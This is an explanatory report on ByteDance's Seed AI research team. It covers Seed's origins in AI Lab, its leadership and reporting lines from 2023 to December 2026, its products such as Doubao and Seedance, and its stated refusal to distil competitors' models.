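# Who leads ByteDance Seed, the company's AI research team

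## What ByteDance Seed is and what came before it

ByteDance Seed is the research team that builds foundation models for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. A foundation model is a large model that learns from broad data and that engineers adapt to many uses. As of December 2026, Wu Yonghui, who came from Google in early 2025, heads Seed, and Zhu Wenjia, its first head, runs one of its departments under Wu. Liang Rubo, ByteDance's chief executive, and Zhang Yiming, its founder, rank above them.

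Most of that account comes from news reports. *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型* (陈 and 高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet LatePost, calls Wu the head of Seed and describes a meeting of the whole team that Zhang and Wu held together in late July 2026. Zhu has reported to Wu since October 2025, according to *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？*, a December 2026 article from the technology news site Leiphone (雷峰网).

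### What Seed makes

ByteDance Seed's home page lists eight teams: language models, infrastructure, vision, speech, multimodal interaction and world models, AI for science, robotics, and responsible AI. Seed has laboratories and jobs in China, Singapore and the United States, according to its profile on the code-hosting site GitHub (ByteDance Seed, 2025).

ByteDance sells Seed's language models under the Doubao brand. It announced the Doubao-Seed-2.0 series on 14 February 2026, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Unveils Doubao 2.0 AI Model to Tackle Complex Tasks* (2026), and released version 2.1 later that year. The models power the Doubao chatbot, which had more than 200 million daily users by August, and outside customers rent them through Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. An earlier Seed model, Seed-Thinking-v1.5, was published in April 2025 and is a reasoning model, which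 means it works through intermediate steps before it answers.

Seed has had more success with video and images. It released its first Seedance video generator in June 2025. Version 1.5 Pro, released that December, produced sound and picture together, and version 2.0 drew wide attention in February 2026. Seed announced version 2.5, which makes 30-second sequences, on 31 July 2026. Seedream is the equivalent for still images, used for posters, retouching and design material. People close to Volcano Engine told 陈 and 高 that Seedance and Seedream together account for more than half of the tokens (the small units of data that models read and write) that customers consume through Doubao models. Language models, the part of Seed's work that outsiders usually compare with OpenAI or Anthropic, make up a modest share.

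The speech group builds models that listen and talk at the same time. In robotics, Seed's researchers reported in December 2025 that a system called GR-RL could lace a shoe through several eyelets without human help, with a success rate of 83.3%. In February 2026, Seed's science group published Protenix-v1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules. It outperforms Google DeepMind's AlphaFold3 when both have the same training-data cutoff, model size and computing budget when run. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) summarises a speech of 3 December 2026 in which Zhu described Anew Labs, an independent drug-discovery company led by Seed's AI pharmaceutical team. Anew Labs has four drug programmes of its own, all preclinical.

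Flow, a separate ByteDance unit, builds Doubao and other AI apps, which Seed does not do. Youjie Li, of Seed's infrastructure group, made the same distinction in slides for a talk, listing Seed2.0, Seedance and Seedream under "model" and Doubao, Coze and Jimeng under "app". Cheng, in *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data*, puts both units on the same organisational level as Douyin, ByteDance's main video business in China. According to 邓 and 张, Seed has been a separate unit since its founding, its head reports directly to ByteDance's top management, and its members have their own incentive scheme in "Doubao shares".

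雷峰网 puts Seed's headcount at about 1,000, and Seed's home page gives no figure. The total would be far higher if it included the people outside the research team who do much of the work behind the models. Cheng, drawing on reporting by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, writes that more than 1,000 people across ByteDance evaluate data for Seedance alone, often with more than ten data staff for each algorithm engineer. In June 2026, ByteDance began to gather its scattered data teams into another top-level unit, also of around 1,000 people.

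### AI Lab, 2016 to 2023

ByteDance had a research department long before it had Seed. It established AI Lab in 2016 to develop language processing, machine learning, computer vision and augmented reality for its content platforms, according to the lab's website, cited by Ding (2020) in *ByteDance AI Lab Head to Leave as TikTok Faces Global Headwinds*. Ma Weiying joined from Microsoft in February 2017 as a ByteDance vice president and head of the lab. The lab had five researchers when it opened and 150 at the end of 2018, as Song writes in *ByteDance's top AI scientist resigns amid TikTok's global setbacks*, citing figures from 36Kr.

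ByteDance confirmed on 28 July 2020 that Ma was leaving. At the time, the United States was considering a ban on TikTok, and India had imposed one a month earlier. Headlines mentioned Ma's departure and the pressure on TikTok together, but neither Ding nor Song offers evidence that one caused the other. ByteDance told 36Kr that Ma had chosen to teach at Tsinghua University out of personal interest and would stay on as a technical consultant. Tsinghua AIR (2024), the university's Institute for AI Industry Research, names Ma as its co-founder in 2020 with Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu.

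Sources differ on who ran the lab next. TAIBO's *Li Hang, the head of ByteAI Lab, has officially stepped down* (2025), which relies on unnamed informants, reports that Li Hang took over in mid-2020 and stayed in charge until June 2025. But when a researcher called Li Lei left for the University of California, Santa Barbara, in August 2021, Yicai Global's *ByteDance Head of AI Quits to Teach at UC Santa Barbara* called him the AI Lab director and Ma his predecessor. The headline of Pandaily's *Wang Changhu, Head of Vision Technology and Former Director of AI Lab* names a third person as a former director. "Director" may have been a rank that several people held at once. The Chinese business magazine Caijing, 财经 (2023), gives Li Hang's title as 总监, which Chinese companies use both for a grade of manager and for the head of a department. If "director" was such a rank, the accounts conflict less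 than they seem to, but they still don't establish who had final authority over the lab between 2020 and 2023.

Li Hang's role is clearer from January 2023, when the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society of computer scientists, interviewed him. ACM (2023) introduced him as a former director of AI Lab who had recently become ByteDance's head of research. He said he was leading teams in language processing, robotics, AI for science and responsible AI. He had earlier directed Huawei's Noah's Ark research laboratory.

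The lab mostly served ByteDance's products. It supplied editing tools for people who make TikTok videos and helped to personalise the feed for viewers, according to The Next Web's *TikTok owner ByteDance’s AI chief to leave as US pressure rises* (2020). The vision group analysed the content of videos for Douyin and its sister apps. In the ACM interview, Li Hang gave two examples of research that had improved a product. The first was the search engine in Toutiao, ByteDance's news app. A search engine can learn which results are relevant from what people click, but people click the top results more often just because they are at the top, so an engine that learns from raw clicks reinforces its earlier ranking. Li's team wrote an algorithm that corrects for position before learning from the clicks. The second example was a desk lamp for primary-school pupils, with a camera and a microphone, that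 could explain a word when a child pointed at it.

This work was useful, but it did not prepare ByteDance for ChatGPT. According to 雷峰网, LatePost reported that the lab's language group had about 100 people before 2023, of whom only about 10 worked on large language models. The others mainly worked on translation and product optimisation. These figures are second-hand and approximate, but they are consistent with what Li chose to talk about in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, and with Caijing's report that April that the company had only just begun to assemble a dedicated team.

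AI Lab did some research before there was a product to use it, and part of it lasted. Zeng Yan joined the lab from university in 2021 and worked with Li Hang on X-VLM, a model that learned to match phrases to whole images and to particular objects in them. She was later first author of PixelDance, a method for generating video from a text description and the first and last frames. Five years after joining the lab, she helps lead Seedance.

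### From AI Lab to Seed, 2023 to 2025

All accounts date Seed's founding to 2023, but they differ on when in the year. South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure* gives "early 2023", while Cheng's article dates the start of both Seed and Flow to the end of the year. Seed's GitHub profile gives only the year.

Caijing's article of April 2023 suggests how both dates could be right. It describes a large-model team that ByteDance had begun to form at the start of the year, with Zhu chiefly responsible. Zhu was then also in charge of product technology at TikTok, and ByteDance's search department reported to him. The article names Xiang Liang, who ran applied machine learning, and Li Hang as the other technical leaders, and notes that the leaders belonged to several different departments. The team was thus a project led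 by managers from other parts of the company, and ByteDance may well have created a separate unit only months later, together with Flow. No document from ByteDance confirms this sequence.

AI Lab then moved into Seed in stages. According to TAIBO's sources, the language group and the PixelDance team started moving in 2023, and Li Hang began reporting to Zhu in 2024. For a time, ByteDance had two groups that took different technical approaches to video generation, AI Lab's PixelDance and a project called Seaweed, which Jiang Lu had joined from Google in 2024. Zeng moved to Seed as the company was combining its video work. Jiang left for Apple in 2025.

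AI Lab's remaining groups, which worked on robotics, AI for science and responsible AI, moved into Seed during 2025, after Wu's arrival. Li Hang also moved. In February, employees with access to ByteDance's internal reporting system told the South China Morning Post that he now reported to Wu instead of Zhu. TAIBO reported that on 16 June 2025 Li stepped down and the internal system began listing him as a consultant. The evidence for this last change is weaker than for the others. 雷峰网's December 2026 article still counts Li among Seed's long-serving researchers and does not mention a departure, though that description might also fit a consultant.

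### Pre-training, post-training and distillation

Seed now divides much of its work by stages of training. Pre-training is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Yicai Global reports in *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* that Seed pre-trained its Seed-OSS language models on Chinese-made chips. Post-training then shapes the model for dialogue, reasoning or particular tasks. To post-train the video model Seedance 1.5 Pro, engineers first trained it further on selected high-quality examples and then used reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system built on human preferences rewards the better outputs.

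In August 2026 Seed's foundation-model organisation created four first-level departments, whose heads report directly to Wu. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) lists them as Pretrain Data, Horizon RL (for reinforcement learning), Product Posttrain-Work and Product Posttrain-Chat. Zhu runs Product Posttrain-Chat, which shapes the conversational models behind consumer products such as Doubao. This is why 王 (2026), in *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！*, a report on the December speech, describes Zhu as a person in charge of post-training.

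Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It is a quick way to catch up with a competitor, but Zhang and Zhu have said Seed will not use it.

### What kinds of evidence there are

The public learns who reports to whom inside Seed mainly from leaked emails and unnamed staff. 钛媒体's *字节Seed大重组*, an October 2026 account of the latest reorganisation, draws on internal emails and earlier press reports. Such sources can be precise about reporting lines and still disagree about what a change means. When Wu arrived in February 2025, insiders said that he would replace Zhu as head of Seed. ByteDance replied, in Pandaily's *ByteDance Adjusts AI Department “Seed”, Yonghui Wu Becomes New Head*, that the two would divide the work and both report to Liang. Official pages and speeches describe what Seed wants to achieve but not who makes the decisions. Seed's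 home page, for example, lists the eight teams but doesn't name their heads.

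## Who has run Seed since 2023, according to press reports and internal emails

Zhu Wenjia ran Seed until Wu Yonghui arrived in February 2025. The two then divided the work for about eight months before Zhu began reporting to Wu. ByteDance has said very little about these changes on the record.

### Zhu Wenjia's Seed

Zhu joined ByteDance in 2015 and worked for years on recommendation algorithms. He served as chief executive of Toutiao and as head of research and development for TikTok worldwide, according to Lv's February 2025 report, *China's TikTok Owner Taps Google AI Expert Wu Yonghui*. 钛媒体's October column describes the TikTok job more narrowly, as running its algorithms. He had managed big products before ByteDance put him in charge of developing a large language model in 2023.

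At Seed, Zhu oversaw both research and its uses. Employees told the South China Morning Post that until February 2025 the people reporting to him included Li Hang of AI Lab and Xiang Liang, who had led development of the Doubao language model. Huang Wenhao, a co-founder of the start-up 01.AI, joined in August 2024 to manage technical projects and also reported to Zhu. Zhu shared hiring with Zhang Yiming, who from the last quarter of 2023 often met AI researchers himself, some of them still doctoral students, according to LatePost reporting relayed by 雷峰网.

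### Wu Yonghui and the February 2025 handover

Wu finished his doctorate in 2008 and went to Google, where he stayed for almost 17 years. He worked on search ranking, then machine translation, then large language models. He was first author of *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), the paper on the neural network that replaced Google Translate's older phrase-by-phrase method. In 2014 he joined Google Brain, the company's deep-learning team. He also became a Google Fellow, a title for Google's most distinguished senior engineers. In September 2023 he became vice-president of research at Google DeepMind. Two ByteDance employees described him to The Information as one of the key researchers in charge of Gemini, Google's main family of models.

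Wu reportedly started at ByteDance on 17 February 2025, and within days press reports differed about his role. Insiders told the Chinese outlet GenAI that they expected him to replace Zhu. According to Pandaily, ByteDance responded that Wu would focus on basic research and Zhu on applying the models, with both reporting to Liang Rubo. TechNode, summarising the Chinese outlet Jiemian, compared Wu's position to that of a chief scientist and still described Zhu as the leader of Seed.

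It is unclear how official ByteDance's answer was. Lv attributed almost the same division of labour to one unnamed source, and said the company had not officially responded to the rumours. TechNode credited people close to ByteDance. The company may have briefed reporters anonymously, which would explain why the reports use such similar wording but attribute it so differently.

The reporting lines are better evidence than the titles. ByteDance's internal system showed that Xiang Liang and Huang Wenhao had moved from Zhu to Wu, along with Li Hang. Zhu stayed in Seed and still reported directly to Liang Rubo, but he no longer managed the person who had led work on the Doubao model. Wu joined as a direct report to Liang, whose other direct reports were ByteDance's most senior executives and TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew. GenAI's insiders were wrong about the formal arrangement, at least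 for the moment, but mostly right about who now directed the research.

One of those insiders explained the hire by comparing Seed's models, saying that the speech model had done best, the video model fell short of world standard, and the language model was only average. DeepSeek, a much smaller Chinese laboratory, had just drawn worldwide attention with its R1 reasoning model and overtaken Doubao in daily users. The insider's explanation is one person's opinion, but it fits the choice of a language-model researcher over another product manager.

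Zhu began reporting to Wu instead of Liang in October 2025, according to 雷峰网 and 钛媒体, neither of which cites a statement from ByteDance. The change put Wu in charge of applications as well as basic research. Later reporting supports this, as every account of the 2026 reorganisation places Zhu in a department inside Wu's organisation.

### How Wu changed the work

Wu began by talking individually with more than 100 of Seed's core researchers, LatePost reported. He found many capable people but poor cooperation between their groups. ByteDance had usually let several teams try different technical approaches at once, then used the results to decide which to fund. This works well enough when nobody knows which approach is best, but it works badly for one very large training run, because different teams supply the data, algorithms and computing systems, and a fault in any of them can delay everyone.

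During 2025 Seed sorted its research into three tiers:

- **Edge** covers long-term exploration.
- **Focus** covers the next generation of models.
- **Base** covers the training and delivery of current models.

The first name was already in use, because ByteDance had launched its Seed Edge programme in January, before Wu arrived. Wu also had groups share data and code across Seed, and had them meet more often. Some teams that had met once every three months now reported monthly, and several core teams discussed their work with each other about every two weeks.

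Seed still ran into serious trouble in the second half of 2025, when it was training the next Doubao model at a larger scale than before. The training became so unstable that for a time it could hardly continue. Several teams spent about three months adjusting the model's architecture and training data, according to LatePost, and Doubao 2.0 came out just before the Chinese New Year holiday.

Gu Quanquan, an associate professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who worked on ByteDance's AI drug research until June 2026, described on LatePost's podcast how Seed reached technical decisions. He said colleagues had put forward some technical proposals months earlier, and the team discussed and tested them at length before settling on the original plan. His account is more useful than most of the evidence about Seed because it is first-hand and he gave it under his own name. However,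 he had already left by then, and people who leave a large organisation often complain that it is slow.

Wu's part in a decision is clearest in the case of Seedance. According to 36Kr, the team was planning its next model in late 2025 when Zeng Yan, who had come up through AI Lab, told her managers at a team dinner that she wanted to train one with at least 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Some colleagues worried about the cost and the chance of failure, and preferred 100 billion. At a formal review inside Seed, Wu and Zhou Chang, who was then in charge of visual and multimodal generation, backed the larger model. 凤凰网科技's *消息称字节Seed核心负责人周畅离职创业，方向物理AI* (2026), a report from the technology desk of the Chinese portal Ifeng, adds that Zeng had also campaigned for the computing power. The resulting Seedance 2.0 became Seed's best-known success, which has probably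 improved the story in the retelling. Still, it is credible that a relatively junior researcher could get an expensive proposal reviewed and that Wu's support helped to get it approved.

### The four departments of August 2026

By August 2026, Wu had moved from changing how groups worked together to reorganizing the groups themselves. Seed added four first-level departments that month. Two serve all of its large models, and two adapt models for use in products.

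Li Chenggang (李成刚) heads Pretrain Data, which merges teams that had separately prepared text, code, images and speech for pre-training. It supplies data for very large models and for models that handle all of those formats together. Tang Shengyu (唐晟宇) heads Horizon RL, the reinforcement-learning department. Its researchers came from post-training, reasoning and visual understanding, and their task is to raise the upper limit of what the models can do, regardless of product.

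Qin Yujia (秦禹嘉) runs Product Posttrain-Work, which trains models for office work, programming and agents (systems that use software to carry out a task in several steps). The department also combines the results and releases the finished agent models. Qin joined Seed in July 2024 through the Top Seed recruitment programme and worked on UI-TARS, a project that teaches a model to operate a computer by reading the buttons and menus on its screen. Two years later, Qin was running a department at the same level as Zhu's. Zhu's department, Product Posttrain-Chat, handles conversation and is Seed's former Application team, renamed.

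Of the four names, Qin's and Zhu's are better supported, because 雷峰网 also reports their positions. Li's and Tang's positions come from the 钛媒体 column. A commentary account called Tech商业 contributed that column, drawing on leaked emails and other outlets' reports. TechNode reported the four departments in August without naming their heads. A fifth department, for safety and alignment, followed in October under Yan Lin, who also reports to Wu.

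Xiang Liang is not on this list but still has a large role. In November 2026 ByteDance moved the developers of Volcano Ark, its model-rental platform, from Volcano Engine to Seed, which extended Seed's responsibilities from building models to running the service that delivers them. The developers' manager, Wu Di, now reports to Xiang, and secondarily to Tan Dai, who runs the cloud business. Sales and customer service did not move. DoNews' *字节组织架构新调整* summarises other media's reports of the internal notice describing these changes.

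### Zhou Chang's rise and disputed exit

Zhou Chang, who worked under Wu, received his doctorate from Peking University in 2017 and joined Alibaba, where he became one of the technical leaders of its Qwen models. ByteDance hired him in August 2024 for a reported eight-figure pay package. Several colleagues came with him, and Alibaba went to arbitration over his non-compete agreement, according to *张楠退场，字节“换血”抗焦虑* (2026), a December article from the Chinese business commentary outlet 字母榜.

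Zhou's first areas at Seed were multimodal interaction (models that combine speech, images and text) and world models, which predict how a physical scene will change. He later took over Seedream and Seedance. When seven senior researchers left during 2025, he and Xiang temporarily covered part of their work, and in June 2026 he took on the robotics team, according to summaries on the news site DoNews. By then he oversaw nearly all of Seed's work on vision, image and video generation, and robotics.

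His responsibilities shrank within months. In the August reorganisation, Seed moved his work on models that interpret images into the main language-model organisation. Zeng Yan meanwhile took on more of his other work. Zeng, who is 29, has reportedly reached a grade equivalent to senior director, and was also hiring researchers to work on language models in the autumn.

On 26 October 2026 rumours spread that Zhou had resigned to start a company. A person close to ByteDance said he had not left, according to a news flash that 第一财经's *Seedance核心研发负责人周畅被曝离职？* (2026) took from another Chinese outlet. Five days later the outlet Z Finance reported that he had left to build a company in physical AI (AI for robots and other machines) with money from a leading US-dollar fund. ByteDance had not responded again when 凤凰网科技 published the news. The two reports need not conflict, because Zhou may have handed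 in his notice but not yet left at the time of the denial.

By December, 字母榜 was treating the departure as settled and naming Zeng as his successor. Z Finance had earlier suggested that someone from TikTok might take over his work. 雷峰网 noted that public accounts differed.

The reason he left is even less certain. 字母榜 argues that managers used to running their own domain leave when a merger takes it away, and notes that Zhou left two months after his own domain was merged. Its earlier article from November, *周畅庞天宇离职，多模态生成失宠了吗？* (2026), argued that image and video generation is expensive to run, that its quality is hard to score, and that large companies have been shifting money towards agents. Both explanations are plausible, but they rest on timing, and Zhou also had an outside reason to leave because investors were approaching him. 雷峰网 found no proof that the reorganisation caused his exit.

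Huang Wenhao, the head of model evaluation, left at about the same time. Before Seed, he had worked at Microsoft Research Asia and led the training of 01.AI's Yi-34B model. After moving to Wu's team in early 2025, he worked mainly on testing models, along with research planning and recruitment. 凤凰网科技 reported on 2 November that unnamed sources had told the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily he might start a company. The date he left is uncertain, because 字母榜 gives late October but the 钛媒体 column had already reported his exit on the 20th. By then, Seed had assigned safety evaluation and outside testing partnerships, which an evaluation head might otherwise have handled, to Yan Lin's new department.

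### Adam Wang's data unit

Adam Wang (王赢磊), who previously ran live streaming and platform responsibility at TikTok, leads ByteDance's new top-level data unit, called AI data and security. The unit is at the same level as Seed, so Wang is Wu's counterpart, and Wu does not control everything that goes into Seed's models.

The data department sets standards for training data, buys it, generates it artificially, cleans it and checks its quality. One of its forerunners was Global Data, which Fu Yue, a member of TikTok's founding team, set up in 2023 with about 100 people. That team first served overseas apps and later bought and checked data for Seed. Other staff came from the group's central data platform and from Flow. ByteDance then put Wang in charge of the combined unit, and Fu left to start a company. 36Kr's original report, *继Seed、Flow后，字节又成立一个AI一级部门，直指「数据」*, cites several independent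 sources. ByteDance did not answer 36Kr's questions.

The boundary between Wang's unit and Li Chenggang's Pretrain Data department is unclear. Both supply data for Seed's models, and 36Kr's sources said ByteDance was still sorting out overlaps among the teams it had merged. Because Li reports to Wu but Wang does not, Wu could not settle a disagreement between Li and Wang about what data to buy or how to use it by himself.

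### The September 2026 cuts to Doubao's dialogue team

In September LatePost reported that ByteDance was cutting Doubao's general Session team by about half, according to a summary of the article in *消息称豆包开始收缩对话团队* (杨, 2026). The team had about 50 people and looked after the chatbot's conversational features. Some of those affected would move to other teams and the rest would lose their jobs. Zhao Qi, the head of Doubao, was behind the change. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026) also gave the figure as half.

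Liu Xing, who runs public relations for Doubao, responded to this report on Weibo on 24 September, writing that the company had only redistributed work. The team had fewer than 50 people, 11 of whom were affected (a little over a fifth), and three of those had left, according to 澎湃新闻's *豆包对话团队砍掉一半？* (2026). 字母榜's *“豆包宇宙”大爆发，chat还是焦点吗？* (2026), published the same day, gave LatePost's figure as a third. The two articles' summaries of LatePost's report also differ on where the staff were going, so LatePost may have revised it.

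The Session team is part of the Doubao product, outside Seed, but LatePost reported that Zhu's department, Product Posttrain-Chat, was shrinking too. The department trains smaller models from Seed's base models for Doubao to use directly. With less demand for that work, some of its staff had moved to Horizon RL and to Qin's Product Posttrain-Work. The person in charge of combining the different versions of the dialogue model had changed twice in a month. 字母榜 noted that Liu's denial did not address any of this.

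Zhu's department has apparently lost people to two departments of the same rank, one led by a researcher who joined in 2024. His position is much weaker than it was in 2023, although ByteDance still chose him to speak publicly about its model research in December 2026.

### Reporting lines, 2023 to December 2026

The table gives the reporting lines by date, with the kind of evidence behind each.

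| Date | Who reported to whom | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to February 2025 | Zhu headed Seed. By the end of the period Li Hang, Xiang Liang and Huang Wenhao reported to him. | Unnamed employees with access to internal systems (South China Morning Post) |
| February 2025 | Wu and Zhu both reported to Liang Rubo. | ByteDance's reply, according to Pandaily; an unnamed source, according to Lv |
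| February 2025 | Li Hang, Xiang and Huang moved from Zhu to Wu. | Unnamed employees (South China Morning Post) |
| October 2025 | Zhu moved from Liang to Wu. | Press accounts without company confirmation (雷峰网, 钛媒体) |
| June 2026 | The robotics team moved under Zhou Chang, who reported to Wu. | Unnamed sources (DoNews, 凤凰网科技) |
| August 2026 | Li Chenggang, Tang Shengyu, Qin Yujia and Zhu headed departments under Wu. | Leaked emails and press reports (钛媒体) |
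| October 2026 | Yan Lin began reporting to Wu as head of the safety department. Huang left, and Zhou reportedly did. | Internal email for Yan; unnamed sources for the exits (钛媒体, 凤凰网科技) |
| November 2026 | Wu Di began reporting to Xiang, with a secondary line to Tan Dai. | Internal notice, second-hand (DoNews) |
| December 2026 | Wu headed Seed, and Zhu still reported to him. | Press accounts; no later change reported (雷峰网) |

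## What Seed's leaders say about AGI, and the programmes set up to pursue it

ByteDance's top managers want Seed to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Since the summer of 2026 they have also told staff to accept being behind competitors for a while as they pursue it. Liang Rubo and Zhang Yiming chose this direction, and Zhu Wenjia explained it at length in December. None of them defined AGI on these occasions. They more often use an even vaguer term, the "upper limit of intelligence".

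### Liang Rubo and Zhang Yiming

In early 2024 Liang complained that ByteDance was slow. He told employees that they were "not sensitive enough to external changes" and had only started talking about ChatGPT in 2023, according to Lim (2024), in *ByteDance CEO is mad at his employees for missing the AI wave*. He warned that ByteDance could become a "mediocre organization" and mentioned a task whose estimate fell from 1,000 person-days to 15 after a closer review.

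Pandaily's *ByteDance's All-In Strategy on AI Development* lists the three formal AI goals that ByteDance presented to staff at a company meeting in February 2025: exploring the upper limits of intelligence, finding new kinds of user interface, and strengthening network effects. The first is the only research goal, and the one Seed's managers have repeated since.

At a company-wide meeting on 6 August 2026, Liang said that Doubao had stayed competitive and Seedance was still among the best video models, but that leading foreign language models had pulled further ahead. ByteDance would keep developing its own and accept being behind for a while, the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported. Another report had attributed this policy to outside pressure, which Liang dismissed as guesswork. He said the real reason was that he wanted the team to delay gratification and build solid technical foundations,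 which were key to reaching AGI in the long run.

By then Zhang had taken a close interest in Seed for years, and he had been meeting researchers himself since late 2023. When ByteDance set up a long-term research programme in January 2025, TechNode, citing LatePost, reported that he had talked to experts and encouraged work on basic questions. 雷峰网's *赌注十万亿* (August 2026) reports that he devotes half his energy to Seed, but gives no source.

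Zhang seldom spoke at Seed's meetings, so his remarks in July 2026 attracted attention. Two employees described them to The Information. Other leaders had been explaining why ByteDance would not distil other companies' models when Zhang joined in. He said ByteDance "should be willing to sacrifice some short-term gains for longer-term goals", according to DoNews, but did not say what those goals were. Insiders told the newspaper 新京报 that he also objected to using other people's outputs to win a temporary place in the rankings. These are all second-hand accounts of a closed meeting, but they agree with one another, and Liang confirmed the policy within days.

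### Zhu Wenjia's December 2026 speech

Zhu spoke on 3 December at the award ceremony for ByteDance's scholarships for young researchers. 邓 and 张 call the speech the first systematic public account of Seed's technical thinking by anyone in its management. Seed posted the text on its official WeChat account, and 凤凰网科技's *字节Seed首次系统披露AGI路线* (2026) reproduces it, so the wording is certain. The tone may be less reliable, because Zhu was addressing the sort of people Seed wants to hire.

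He compared AI with the scientific revolution of the 16th and 17th centuries and thought its effects might be larger. He said models had gone from gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad to settling the Riemann hypothesis in little more than a year, and that AGI could cure diseases, find new materials and reveal new laws of physics.

He said ByteDance was not at the front and that the gap to the "frontier labs" (邓 and 张 give OpenAI and Anthropic as examples) was still fairly large. Those companies started earlier and had more research experience and resources. In the second half of 2024 they were already betting on test-time compute, or letting a model do more computation on each question before it answers. AI then improved at programming faster than Seed had expected.

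Data was another weakness. Citing industry guesses, Zhu said the leading laboratories might pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, several times what Chinese companies use. At least half of those tokens could be synthetic, meaning written by models. A laboratory might have to generate 1,000 trillion synthetic tokens to get 100 trillion usable ones, which Seed can't easily do without a great deal of computing power.

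Zhu ended by describing the business risk. He said ByteDance might not reach the top tier, and that if it insisted on doing its own research and fell behind, it could end up in a very weak position or suffer serious consequences.

### The argument about distillation

Zhu gave two reasons for refusing to distil. The first is that the method will stop working. Developers who distil a reasoning model want its written intermediate steps, and Zhu expects those steps to become harder to read as models do more of their thinking in internal numerical states instead of words. Copying the steps that remain visible would teach a new model less.

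Zhu considers the second reason more important. If Seed changed its pre-training data and another group added several trillion tokens of high-quality distilled data during post-training, the finished model would improve quickly. But nobody could tell how good the pre-training was, and a mistake in it might go unnoticed. Zhu argued that a team that works this way for long never develops a coherent method of its own and has little basis for original work.

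The first reason is a forecast that may prove right, and Seed itself is working on models that reason internally, but it is no argument against distilling the readable reasoning that was available in 2025 and 2026. The second is stronger, though a laboratory has ways around the problem. It can test a model before post-training starts, and Zhu did something like this in the same speech when he said that Seed's pre-training loss, the error a model makes in predicting its training data, had fallen fairly quickly during the year. It can also post-train one copy with distilled data and another without. Distillation still makes diagnosis harder, because loss is an imperfect guide to how a finished model will reason and duplicate runs use up scarce chips. But the danger is mainly to a team's habits, since people who get good scores from borrowed data have less reason to look for faults in their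 own.

Zhu's own speech contains a counterexample to his claim about original work. He praised DeepSeek for developing Hyper-Connections, a Seed invention, further and using the result in its V4 model. But DeepSeek is one of the companies that Anthropic has accused of distilling Claude.

雷峰网's August article adds an argument that Zhu didn't make. It cites a 2024 study in *Nature* which found that models trained repeatedly on AI-generated data gradually lose rare kinds of information, which is called model collapse. This is a real problem for careless training, but it can't be a general objection to AI-generated data if, as Zhu believes, such data makes up half of what the leading laboratories use for pre-training.

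Distilling saves much time and computing power, because the new model learns from the reasoning steps of an existing one. Staff told The Information that people inside ByteDance saw the refusal to distil as one reason why Seed's language models trailed those of other Chinese laboratories. In August, 雷峰网 found Seed 2.1 Pro in 21st place in the rankings of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Moonshot's Kimi K3 Max was second and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max fourth, with models from Zhipu and DeepSeek seventh and eighth. ByteDance's rule against distilling has probably held its models back somewhat, but the rankings can't show how much, because these companies differ in many other ways.

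Researchers at Seed have argued about it. 雷峰网 counts three rounds: after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, after competitors got Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which ByteDance could not buy, and after the release of Kimi K3. The outlet reports that Zhang said no each time.

### How old and how strict the ban is

The policy dates from 2023, according to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026), which draws on The Information. 雷峰网 reports that in April 2023 ByteDance forbade staff to mix text generated by GPT models into training data. Anthropic later alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and that Alibaba's Qwen operation had made 28.8 million more. In July 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened Chinese firms with sanctions. A ban from 2023 can't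 have been a response to that threat, which supports Liang's denial, although the threat gave ByteDance a good reason to publicise the ban.

ByteDance was not on Anthropic's list. This is useful evidence, but it covers only Anthropic's models and only what Anthropic detected.

Lim relays a December 2023 report in The Verge that ByteDance had used OpenAI's technology to train its chatbot, in breach of OpenAI's terms, and adds that OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account. An executive at another big Chinese technology company also told 雷峰网's AI publication that ByteDance distilled at first and that Zhang later changed course. Either the ban came later than reported, or staff did not fully follow it for some months.

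ByteDance now backs the rule with technical checks. 第一财经 reported in August that Seed monitors for unusual calls to outside models and filters data from open-source ones. The rule is narrower than some headlines suggest. TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation* (2026) points out that the original report did not describe a company-wide ban on every form of distillation. Seed lists "model distillation" among the research topics for new recruits in image and video generation. Engineers often distil a company's own large model into a smaller, cheaper one, and Zhu and Zhang's objections do not apply to that practice.

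### One large model, and the money for it

Zhu used the same reasoning about concentration to explain why ByteDance has not bought stakes in other companies that build general-purpose language models. He said the company could see what abilities appear at the largest scale only by putting its resources in one place. Seed's next base model will have more parameters, which should help it pick up valuable patterns that occur only rarely in the data. He thinks small models may do everyday tasks well but reach their limit sooner on unusual ones. His argument against buying stakes makes more sense as a statement of where managers' attention should go than as an account of ByteDance's finances, since a minority stake in a start-up would probably be small beside its spending on data centres.

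ByteDance has fewer advanced chips than its American competitors, so Zhu wants Seed to get more out of each one. He gave several examples of work in this direction:

- **MegaScale**, a training system from 2023, used more than 55% of its chips' theoretical capacity, at least 1.3 times the figure for the main open-source framework of the time.
- **VeRL**, which Seed released as open-source software in 2024, speeds up reinforcement learning, and many other developers now use it.
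- **Hyper-Connections**, also from 2024, widens the path along which information travels between a model's layers. Seed found that one type of model trained 1.8 times as fast with it.

These results are solid, but Seed published them, so competitors can use them too, as DeepSeek did. They make up for a shortage of chips only while Seed keeps finding new results before its competitors do.

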